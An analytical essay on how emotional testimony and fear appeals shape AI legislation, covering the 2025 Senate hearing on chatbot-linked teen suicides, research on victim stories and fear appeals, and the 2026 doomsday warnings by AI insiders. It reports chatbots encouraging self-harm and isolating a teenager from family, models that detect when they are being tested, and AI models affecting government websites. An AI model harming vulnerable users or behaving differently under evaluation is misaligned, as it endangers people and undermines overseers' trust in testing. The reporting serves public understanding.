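On 16 September 2025, three parents told a US Senate subcommittee what they believed AI chatbots had done to their children. Two of the children had died by suicide, and the third was living in a residential treatment centre. Nobody had staged these events, so most of the doubts about laboratory demonstrations don't apply to them. The senators still had to judge how much the chatbots were to blame, how many other children were at risk, and which law would help.

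### The Senate hearing and the bills around it

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses. A mother from East Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said that within months of starting to use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, her son changed from a happy, sociable teenager into one who shut himself away, stopped eating and harmed himself. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, lost her son Sewell Setzer at 14 after what she called prolonged abuse by chatbots on the same app. Matthew Raine's son Adam died at 16. Raine said Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as his closest companion.

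The parents asked for different things. Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before release, and the right to sue in open court. Garcia urged Congress to make companies put safety and transparency ahead of profit, without naming a bill. Raine made one request, asking OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, either to guarantee that the product was safe or to withdraw GPT-4o, the version Adam had used. The two professional witnesses made the most requests. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called for age checks, limits on companion chatbots for under-18s, company liability and mandatory safety tests. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted privacy protections for minors and a ban on chatbots that pose as therapists.

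No AI company testified. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said he had invited the companies and that they had stayed away to avoid accountability. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer told NPR (2025) that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer, but Hawley said at the hearing that the companies were doing "Nothing. Not a thing." Raine, his own witness, gave a slightly different account, mentioning that OpenAI had promised to do better and complaining that it wanted 120 days.

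Two days later Hawley demanded documents from five companies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). In October he introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and criminally penalize companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of dead and injured children watched (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The vote allowed the full Senate to consider the bill (IAPP, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*), but it does not seem to have gone further. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider its language too broad (The Record,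 *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

Congress is considering other bills as well. At the hearing, Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat, announced the AI LEAD Act, which would give people a federal right to sue AI companies for harm their systems cause. He and Hawley introduced it later that month. In June 2026, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework for chatbots and children (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

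Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut used the hearing to promote the Kids Online Safety Act, an older bill that would give online platforms a duty of care towards children. A Senate committee unanimously sent the bill to the floor in August 2026, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The House had passed its own package by a large majority in June (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*). Several senators called that package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

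The September hearing can't account for all of this, since the committee had voted unanimously on children's online safety before. But Durbin attributed that earlier unanimity to earlier testimony. He said real people had told senators about their family tragedies, and an issue that had been "far away came close to home."

### What testimony can establish

Testimony can show how a harm happened. Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. When she later found his chats, she saw that the messages about self-harm dated from when he began to harm himself. A table of injuries per million users would include neither fact, and both matter to a legislator deciding whether parental controls are enough.

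Some of the most useful testimony was about what happened afterwards. Doe said the company had argued that her son, at 15, accepted a contract that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said she still could not read her son's last messages because the company had called them trade secrets. Survey designers would probably not have known to ask about either.

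Statistics also tend to leave out what it is like to live with a harm and who else it affects. Doe described two years of wondering whether her son would reach 18, and the trauma her other three children suffered. An official counting patients in treatment centres could include her son but miss the five other people in the family.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young defended testimony on similar grounds in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), arguing that a debate limited to dispassionate argument favours people trained in it. Stories let others explain wrongs for which public debate has no accepted terms yet. Her example is sexual harassment, which women described to each other before it had a name or the law recognised it. Doe encountered such a gap when she took her son to a psychologist and heard that a chatbot "isn't real." She asked whether it would matter more if a person had done the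 same thing, and the answer was yes.

Young knew that people can use stories to manipulate. She thought they could do the same with arguments, and that the remedy in both cases was for other people to challenge what was said. That remedy is weaker when nobody wants to contradict the speaker.

The parents' testimony alone could not establish how much the chatbots were to blame. Raine said it was clear to him, looking back, that ChatGPT had changed his son's behaviour and ultimately taken his life. A father can describe the change and read out the messages, but nobody can observe whether Adam would have lived without the chatbot, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Raine also said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count is better evidence about the product than his hindsight, because anyone with the chat logs can check it.

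### Connecting one case to the general

In *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), the political theorist John Dryzek accepts testimony in public deliberation only if it does not coerce anyone and can connect the particular to the general. A legislature cannot base a law on a story about one person's suffering unless the story is connected to a more general problem.

A story can be general in two ways. It may raise a general principle, such as that no company should be able to keep a dead child's messages from his mother, and then it need not be typical. Or it may stand for a pattern of events, in which case frequency matters. Some details generalise with little further evidence. If the $100 cap is in the app's standard contract, one family's experience shows the rule for every user. A boy's reaction to a chatbot is harder to generalise from, because another boy might laugh at the same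 messages.

Torney tried to show that the cases were part of a pattern. He called the dead children's stories "the tip of the iceberg" and cited polling in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions. But the poll measured use, and most of those teenagers may have come to no harm. His stronger evidence came from tests in which researchers posed as teenagers. Even when they made obvious references to suicide, Meta's chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. That fault is in the product, so any user might encounter it. Neither the poll nor the tests support Hawley's much broader claim about what was happening to "millions of other Americans."

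The rate of harm is hard to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not distinguish people the chatbot harmed from those it helped or did not affect.

Even a story that meets Dryzek's conditions doesn't settle most of what a bill should say. Adam Raine used a general-purpose chatbot, so whether a ban on AI companions would have covered it depends on how the law defines a companion. Companies lobby over these definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. The same article features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a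 year. A story like hers can persuade a legislature to pass a law without giving her any say over which products the law exempts.

Critics of regulation worry about the opposite mistake. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns against moral panic. Ambrose thinks many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and prefers meaningful parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Doe's testimony complicates the case for parental controls, because she had them and they did not work.

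### The identifiable-victim effect

People who distrust victim testimony often cite the identifiable-victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to one named person than to many people described by numbers. The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Experimenters paid people on and around a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

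| Experiment | Condition | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (121 people) | Letter alone | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | After a short lesson on the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third (159 people) | Rokia or figures alone | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Third | Rokia with the figures added | $1.43 | not applicable |
| Fourth (165 people) | After questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
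| Fourth | After arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The wording of the lesson made no difference in the second experiment. In the other experiments, thinking deliberately led people to give less to Rokia and no more to the millions. If this also happened in a hearing, an advocate who added numbers to a story to make it more accurate might leave the audience caring less about the victims overall.

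Small and colleagues claimed only that people were inconsistent in their giving. They did not claim that people gave too much to Rokia or too little to the others, since there is no correct size for a gift. They also conceded that the public might give less in total without poster children.

Later research found the effect to be very small. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in help. The effect was more reliable when the appeal asked for money and showed a single poor child. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, found signs that positive results were more likely to be published, and estimated a correlation of 0.002 after correcting for this.

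Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the Rokia experiments. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Given the replication's margin of error, identifiability explains at most 0.3 per cent of the variation in donations, compared with about 6 per cent in the first experiment. A replication of a related study by Kogut and Ritov found no effect either among 1,835 American participants, although they only said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give.

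These results give little support to the claim that hearing about a named child overwhelms a senator's judgment. They also do not show that testimony has no influence, because reading a charity letter is very different from listening to a bereaved parent in the same room. A story can also influence people in ways its teller does not want. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found in 1991 that viewers who saw television reports about individual poor people were more inclined to blame the poor than viewers who saw reports about poverty in general. A story about one family's chatbot might lead people to blame the parents. Hawley seemed to expect this, because he began his questions by asking Doe about every precaution she had taken.

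### Trials with policymakers

Brownson and colleagues (2011) gave nearly 300 state-level policymakers one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, built around either a story or data. Staffers were more inclined to use and share the briefs built around stories, and legislators those built around data. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a 2020 review, highlights this kind of split between staffers and legislators. It also cites two studies in which testimony or description worked as well as data. One of them suggests that this holds particularly for people who attract sympathy, a group that presumably includes children.

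In a trial on obesity, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, 331 local officials each rated one of four briefs. Of those who read the usual kind of brief, 58.5 per cent agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act through planning rules, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who read a story. About a third of all the officials said their brief had affected them emotionally, with broadly similar figures for each version, so the story may not have been moving.

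A written brief about planning rules is a weak test of how much a mother can sway officials in person, and both trials measured officials' opinions of a document, not their votes. Few trials test stories on officials. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, for instance, researchers emailed state legislators about child maltreatment but varied only the type of data. The limited evidence suggests that legislators can resist a story quite well, at least when they read it.

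### Nayirah

On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus. The organisers gave her name only as Nayirah. She said she had volunteered in a Kuwaiti hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story several times, and senators cited it before the Senate voted 52 to 47 the following January to authorise war.

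A year later the journalist John R. MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped prepare her appearance. Its client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, got almost all its money from the Kuwaiti government. After the war, human rights investigators found no reliable evidence of the killings, and Amnesty International withdrew its earlier support for the story.

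This was manipulation on almost any account, for several reasons:

1. The central claim was, as far as anyone has been able to establish, false.
2. The organisers hid who the witness was, and her father's post was exactly the fact that would have made members more cautious.
3. They hid that a foreign government seeking American military help was paying for the campaign.
4. They said that withholding her surname protected her family in Kuwait. This was a respectable reason, and it also made her account very hard to check.
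5. She spoke to a caucus, which is an informal group of members. It looked like a congressional hearing on television, but she had not taken an oath and could not have committed perjury.

A dry written report with the same false claim and the same concealed sponsor would also have been manipulative. The horror of the image made these faults more damaging. The firm's defenders said it had believed her. If so, under Noggle's 1996 account, the firm would not be guilty of trying to spread a falsehood about incubators, but it would still be guilty of deceiving Congress about who was speaking.

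Jane Doe also testified without giving her name. But she was under oath, and she began by telling the senators that she was suing Character.AI, which knew who she was from the lawsuit. Her real name would have exposed her son without giving anyone a reason to doubt her. Garcia and Raine also mentioned their lawsuits, so senators could take into account the families' interest in how the public saw these companies.

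### A rare case and a grieving witness

Even a true story, openly told, can mislead if the case is rare. In 1995 Robert Sanders, a Maryland lawyer, lost his seven-year-old daughter Alison when an airbag struck her in a low-speed crash. The federal road safety agency estimates that airbags killed about 290 people in such crashes between 1990 and 2008 and had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. A legislator who knew only about Alison might have wanted to remove airbags from cars, which would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

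Sanders campaigned for warnings and safer designs instead, and his daughter's death was relevant evidence for those changes. A rare death is reason enough for a change that prevents such deaths and causes few others. His story passes the four-condition test described earlier when it is used to support a redesign, but it would fail if used to support a ban without the number of lives saved.

A witness's grief can create a different problem by making lawmakers reluctant to voice doubts, which is closer to pressure than to trickery. When Senators Hawley and Durbin questioned the parents, neither asked whether anything besides a chatbot might explain what had happened. They may have had no doubts, but a senator who did would have had to raise them with a mother who had just described finding her son.

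The parents' presence may also have affected the vote on the GUARD Act seven and a half months later. Hawley shared testimonials from families in the room and said, "This has got to stop," according to Medill (2026), a student news service at Northwestern University. K-12 Dive reports that he also spoke about Sewell Setzer's death. Blumenthal thanked the parents and called the issue "a matter of life or death," according to his office. An outsider can't tell from the unanimous vote whether every member thought the bill was sound or whether some shared the civil liberties groups' concerns but supported it because the parents were watching. Child safety is popular enough that the vote might have been unanimous even if the parents had not been there.

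The parents were entitled to be there, as lobbyists are, and it would be odd to shield lawmakers from seeing the people their decisions affect. How much pressure the parents' presence puts on members depends largely on the chair. Members risk little by dissenting if they can propose an amendment or ask for better evidence without anyone treating it as an insult to the dead. Hawley's remark in September that anybody sane would question Mark Zuckerberg's plans for AI friends did not encourage such openness.

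### How courts handle upsetting evidence

Judges must decide whether jurors may see evidence that is both informative and upsetting. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US court may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. The drafters' notes define unfair prejudice as a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the probative value, the rule favours admitting evidence.

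In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit that he had a felony conviction, so that the jury would not hear it was for an assault causing serious injury. The Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that the trial judge should have kept the details of the conviction out. The details added nothing about his legal status, the only relevant point, and might have led jurors to convict him for being violent.

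But the Court also said that prosecutors may normally prove a case with the evidence they choose. "A syllogism is not a story," Justice David Souter wrote. Jurors may need the full account of what happened before they feel able to reach the verdict the law requires.

One test of a vivid exhibit is therefore what it adds to the plainer evidence available. Many of Hawley's posters pass, because senators needed to read the chatbot's own words to judge how it had spoken about self-harm. Another poster showed the chatbot attacking the Bible. Hawley presented this as an attempt to separate a boy from his family, which is relevant, but the poster probably did more to influence which side religious viewers took.

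In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a jury deciding whether to impose a death sentence may hear how the murder affected the victim's family. The defendant had murdered a woman and her two-year-old daughter. The woman's mother testified that the surviving son, aged three at the time of the attack, cried for his mother and sister. Four years earlier the Court had barred such testimony from death penalty cases, partly because a defendant could hardly dispute it without offending the jury. It reversed itself in *Payne*, reasoning that the harm a crime does is relevant to its punishment. A defendant can still challenge testimony so inflammatory that it makes the trial fundamentally unfair. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought such evidence only encouraged jurors to decide by emotion.

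Experiments with mock jurors partly support his worry. Douglas and colleagues (1997) gave people a written account of a murder trial, with or without graphic photographs of the victim. Those who saw the photographs convicted about twice as often, yet generally believed they had acted fairly. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) found that gruesome photographs made participants angrier with the defendant and more impressed by the prosecution's case. But neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate, so gore doesn't fully explain the effect. In a 2017 study by Jessica Salerno, gruesome photographs raised convictions in colour but not in black and white, which suggests that courts can sometimes make an image less shocking without losing the information it contains.

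In these experiments, jurors' horror at a death seems to have influenced their view of who caused it. A committee could make the same mistake. A child's suffering is relevant to whether lawmakers should act against its causes, but it is not evidence that a particular product helped cause it.

### Hearings without a judge

No one in a legislature has a judge's duty to keep out prejudicial evidence. The chair of a committee chooses most of the witnesses, and no opposing lawyer cross-examines them. The chair also often has a bill to promote, as Hawley soon did. But legislators have advantages over jurors, because they can ask for more evidence, hear the other side a week later, and amend a law that works badly.

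Excluding testimony would also do more damage in a legislature than in a court, because representatives owe their constituents a hearing, while jurors have no duty to hear from everyone a crime has affected. Young's argument is strongest for people whose complaint does not yet have a name. The weighing that Rule 403 requires still makes sense, but a chair would have to use it to decide how to arrange a hearing, not which witnesses to exclude.

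Members could ask an expert about cause and frequency so that they don't have to ask a parent. Torney and Prinstein could have answered such questions in September, but both had come to argue for regulation, and a public health statistician with no stake in the outcome would have been better. Leaving time between the testimony and the vote also helps, and the GUARD Act had months. Members could use that time to read the bill and ask which of the children it would have protected, and how.

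To reveal hidden sponsors, House committees also require nongovernment witnesses to disclose certain payments from foreign governments related to the hearing's subject. Such a rule might have exposed Kuwait's role in Nayirah's appearance if she had spoken to a committee rather than a caucus.

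## When a warning of catastrophe is a fair use of fear

The parents who spoke to the Senate in September 2025 described things that had already happened. People who warn that AI could kill everyone are describing something that hasn't. Critics often call their warnings fearmongering, but frightening an official isn't wrong in itself. Public health campaigns frighten people on purpose, often with good reason, and psychologists and health officials have argued for decades about when this works and when it is fair.

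### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people believe or do by making them afraid of a harm it describes. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In her account, listeners judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

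A listener who thinks she can respond to a warning tries to control the danger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* gives the example of someone who gets vaccinated after being warned about an infection. A listener who sees no way to respond tries to control her fear instead, for instance by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

Researchers had noticed such defences long before Witte. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures on tooth decay that differed in how frightening they were. The mildest lecture improved the dental habits of a net 36 per cent of students, and the most frightening only 8 per cent. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified, including inattention, hostility to the speaker, and later forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

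An official's position is more complicated than a student's. A junior member of Congress may believe that a proposed law would work but be unable to get a vote on it. Nobody can promise her that it would work, either. Dentists know that brushing protects teeth, but no one has comparable evidence about how to control an AI system more capable than people.

### How much difference fear makes

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation compared with a milder message or none. Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had a similar effect on attitudes. The effect of fear was 0.43 when the message told people they could do something effective about the threat, and 0.21 when it did not.

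These results support only part of Witte's theory. Information about how to respond did help, but messages without it still had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, however, describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents say that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases.

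Fear also seems to change opinions more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one had measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a frightening flipchart and people who saw one without the fear appeal.

Most of this research tested health messages on the public, so it is weak evidence of how officials react to warnings about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for actions people take once, such as a screening test, than for those they must repeat. If the same is true of legislators, fear may help win a vote on an AI bill but do less to sustain the years of supervision that would follow.

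### Whether frightening people respects them

A message can be effective and still be unethical. Ronald Bayer, a historian of public health ethics, told Finger Lakes Public Radio (2015) that people in his field usually ask only whether a campaign works, and rarely say that one works but they shouldn't run it.

Fear can arguably support autonomy, because people can't choose freely if they don't grasp what they are risking. Some of the bioethicists who first wrote about fear campaigns in the 1980s already held this view, which is a reply to the objection that fear threatens autonomy by pushing people towards a choice instead of letting them make it. *Images in Cigarette Warning Labels* (Thrasher, Osman and Anshari, 2013) cites a survey in which 28 per cent of smokers did not know that smoking shortens life. It also cites a study of 12th-grade daily smokers, only 3 per cent of whom expected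 to be smoking in five years' time. Seven to nine years later, 63 per cent still smoked every day. A frightening picture might have made those teenagers' expectations more accurate.

The other main objection is stigma. Bayer, Amy Fairchild and their colleagues have traced how differently it affected campaigns against smoking and HIV. From 2005 New York City's health department ran frightening advertisements about smoking and obesity, which the public largely accepted. In 2010 it tried the same approach with "It's Never Just HIV", which warned young men of colour who have sex with men that HIV can lead to bone loss, dementia and anal cancer. Columbia Public Health's *Are Scare Tactics Off the Table for Public Health Campaigns Targeting HIV?* reports a "firestorm of controversy", with the sharpest criticism from people who saw themselves as socially vulnerable. The department kept using fear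 against smoking and obesity but by 2015 seemed to have given it up for HIV.

Fairchild told Finger Lakes Public Radio that campaigners had made smoking seem abnormal, whereas critics of the HIV campaign feared it would add to the stigma a group already faced. She and Bayer nonetheless conclude that health authorities may use fear to make people feel a risk as well as know about it, provided they consider the burden on vulnerable groups.

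The stigma objection has little force against most warnings about AI, since they mainly discredit a few rich companies. It would matter more if a briefing on biological weapons left officials suspicious of every foreign biology student. Fairchild and Bayer's defence of fear is also harder to apply to AI than to tobacco. Health departments knew how many smokers died and that quitting would help, whereas a campaigner who warns of extinction from AI has neither kind of evidence.

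### Whether a picture can be frightening and factual

American courts have had to decide whether a picture can arouse strong emotion and still state a fact. A 2009 law required large colour pictures on cigarette packets, and tobacco companies argued that the requirement violated their right to free speech. The government can generally make a company print purely factual and uncontroversial information more easily than a plea.

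In August 2012 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2 to 1 for the tobacco companies. It thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to make people quit, not just inform them. Some of the agency's pictures, such as a crying woman and a man in a T-shirt that read "I QUIT", gave no information about what smoking does. The companies also objected that the agency had studied viewers' emotional responses when choosing the pictures, which resembles the briefer testing six clips and picking the one that shifts opinion most. Thrasher and colleagues, who support pictorial warnings, reply that nobody disputes that smoking can cause the diseases shown, and that a picture's emotional effect doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

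The FDA tried again in 2020 with 11 realistic illustrations, each tied to a particular harm. One shows a man with a clouded eye beside a statement that smoking causes cataracts, which can lead to blindness. In March 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that these warnings were factual and uncontroversial even if they aroused emotion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. In January 2025 a trial judge in Texas postponed the warnings again, this time because he thought the FDA had probably exceeded its powers by requiring 11 warnings when Congress had specified nine.

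The two appeals courts disagreed about how much an emotional effect counts against a picture, but they were also judging different pictures. Unlike a clouded eye, which shows what the words beside it describe, a crying woman could illustrate almost any misfortune. Many pictures in warnings about AI are closer to the crying woman. For example, a mushroom cloud on a slide about superintelligence adds dread but doesn't show how AI would cause a disaster.

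The D.C. Circuit also objected to the telephone number for help with quitting, and even the dissenting judge agreed, because the number did not describe a health effect of smoking. But Thrasher and colleagues think it is ethically worse to frighten smokers without telling them where to get help, and Tannenbaum's results suggest that including such information also makes fear appeals more effective. A speaker who wants only to state facts may therefore leave out the information a frightened listener most needs.

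### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and admitted their fear in private. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

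Two current Anthropic employees backed him publicly, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising such systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

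Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by Wednesday evening. That day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He pointed to recent cyber incidents at AI companies and to models that detect when someone is testing them, which he called "a daily fact" of the work.

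Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes a wide range of proposals:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.
- Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to turn off any AI system.
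- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

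### Panic, exaggeration and money

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argued that Coxon had set off a "mass panic", the worst conditions for making good policy, and that the government could use existing laws. The worry about haste is reasonable, but there was little haste. A select committee is a slow response to an emergency, and Lieu had written his bill before Coxon resigned. Solender put "panic" in the headline but described federal lawmakers as having only "concepts of a plan".

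Others thought Coxon had exaggerated. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker may have thought about the claim and found it unconvincing. This could also be the defensive reaction Witte described, especially as nobody had offered the lawmaker a proven remedy, but an advocate who assumes that every dismissal is denial can't learn from officials when he is wrong.

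Critics most often alleged a commercial motive. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. According to VandeHei and Allen, critics claim that AI companies hype their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller competitors.

This charge fits Coxon badly. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money by speaking when he did. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI irresponsible would be an odd way to promote them. Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, but The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the episode might complicate the company's plan to go public.

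That weekend Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of what was happening with safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei also suggested letting the largest companies coordinate, which Wimbish and Dayen saw as the beginnings of a cartel. They thought the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast both companies were spending money. Some critics said the warnings were meant to attract investors, and others said they were a cover for financial weakness. Either could be true of a particular executive, but critics can find a financial motive both when a company sells shares and when it cancels the sale, so such theories are not much help in judging whether AI is dangerous.

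Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said in its *Statement* (2026) that people should believe AI executives about the danger, but called them self-interested billionaires whom nobody should trust to write the rules. It wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) made a more specific version of the commercial charge in April 2026, before Coxon resigned. It argued that companies talk about extinction to draw politicians away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Kayser-Bril points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was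 repeating the industry's warnings, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. This sequence is suggestive, but other things happened in those years too, including the release of ChatGPT, and Kayser-Bril offers the companies' motive as a guess.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants generally remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

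This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that fearing extinction more must mean worrying less about other harms. It doesn't show that officials can't be distracted. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, and they did not have to choose between the problems. A committee does, because it can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and deepfakes. Its members could stay equally worried about both and still neglect one. The experiments also couldn't detect a company using talk of extinction to gain a role in writing the rules.

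In 2026, the bills on children's online safety advanced in congressional committee, while attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills failed. This is a little evidence about officials, and it doesn't favour the distraction theory.

### Irritation in Washington

By late October the mood had worsened. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House advisers, including some who favour AI, wanted AI leaders to stop talking and build their products safely. They complained that executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio had written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

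The politicians Curi quotes made different complaints. Moreno thought Amodei was frightening people. John Curtis of Utah said the industry was failing to sell AI's value to the public, a criticism that leaves open whether the warnings are accurate. Ro Khanna of California objected that executives like Altman expect the world to accept some harm in return for AI's benefits, and someone with that objection might well want to hear more about the harm.

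Officials were also angry with Anthropic for saying too little. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told the government on 8 October and published an account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. If the official was right, the company was warning Washington about what AI might do while withholding news of incidents involving its own models. Officials can also check incidents like these more easily than a prediction.

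### Sincerity, accuracy and proportion

The warners reply to all these critics that they were saying what they believed. Coxon went further and suggested that the calm speakers were the misleading ones. An executive might privately think there is a one in ten chance that everyone will die, but describe this to a senator as a challenge the industry takes seriously. The senator would then leave with too little fear, and a rule against alarming language would favour the executive.

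Sincerity is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, at least on Noggle's 1996 account, which judges manipulation by the speaker's own beliefs. But it doesn't show that the fear is justified, because a sincere warning can be inaccurate, or accurate about a danger but out of proportion to it.

Coxon's lost shares and his colleagues' willingness to embarrass their employer are fairly strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of accuracy. These researchers have seen unreleased models, so their fear may reflect things that outsiders don't know. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take a job in AI safety, and three colleagues who have looked at much the same evidence are not three independent witnesses. Marks's remark about senior staff has the same weakness, since senior staff may know more or may have joined because they were more worried.

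Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and an official finds them equally credible. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the official should favour the second forecaster by only about 53 to 47, because both thought survival was more likely than extinction. Officials therefore have to check the smaller claims behind a warning, such as whether models can detect when they are being tested or whether AI is speeding up its own development. VandeHei and Allen call the September warnings impossible to validate or appraise, which is true of the headline claim but not of all the reasons for it.

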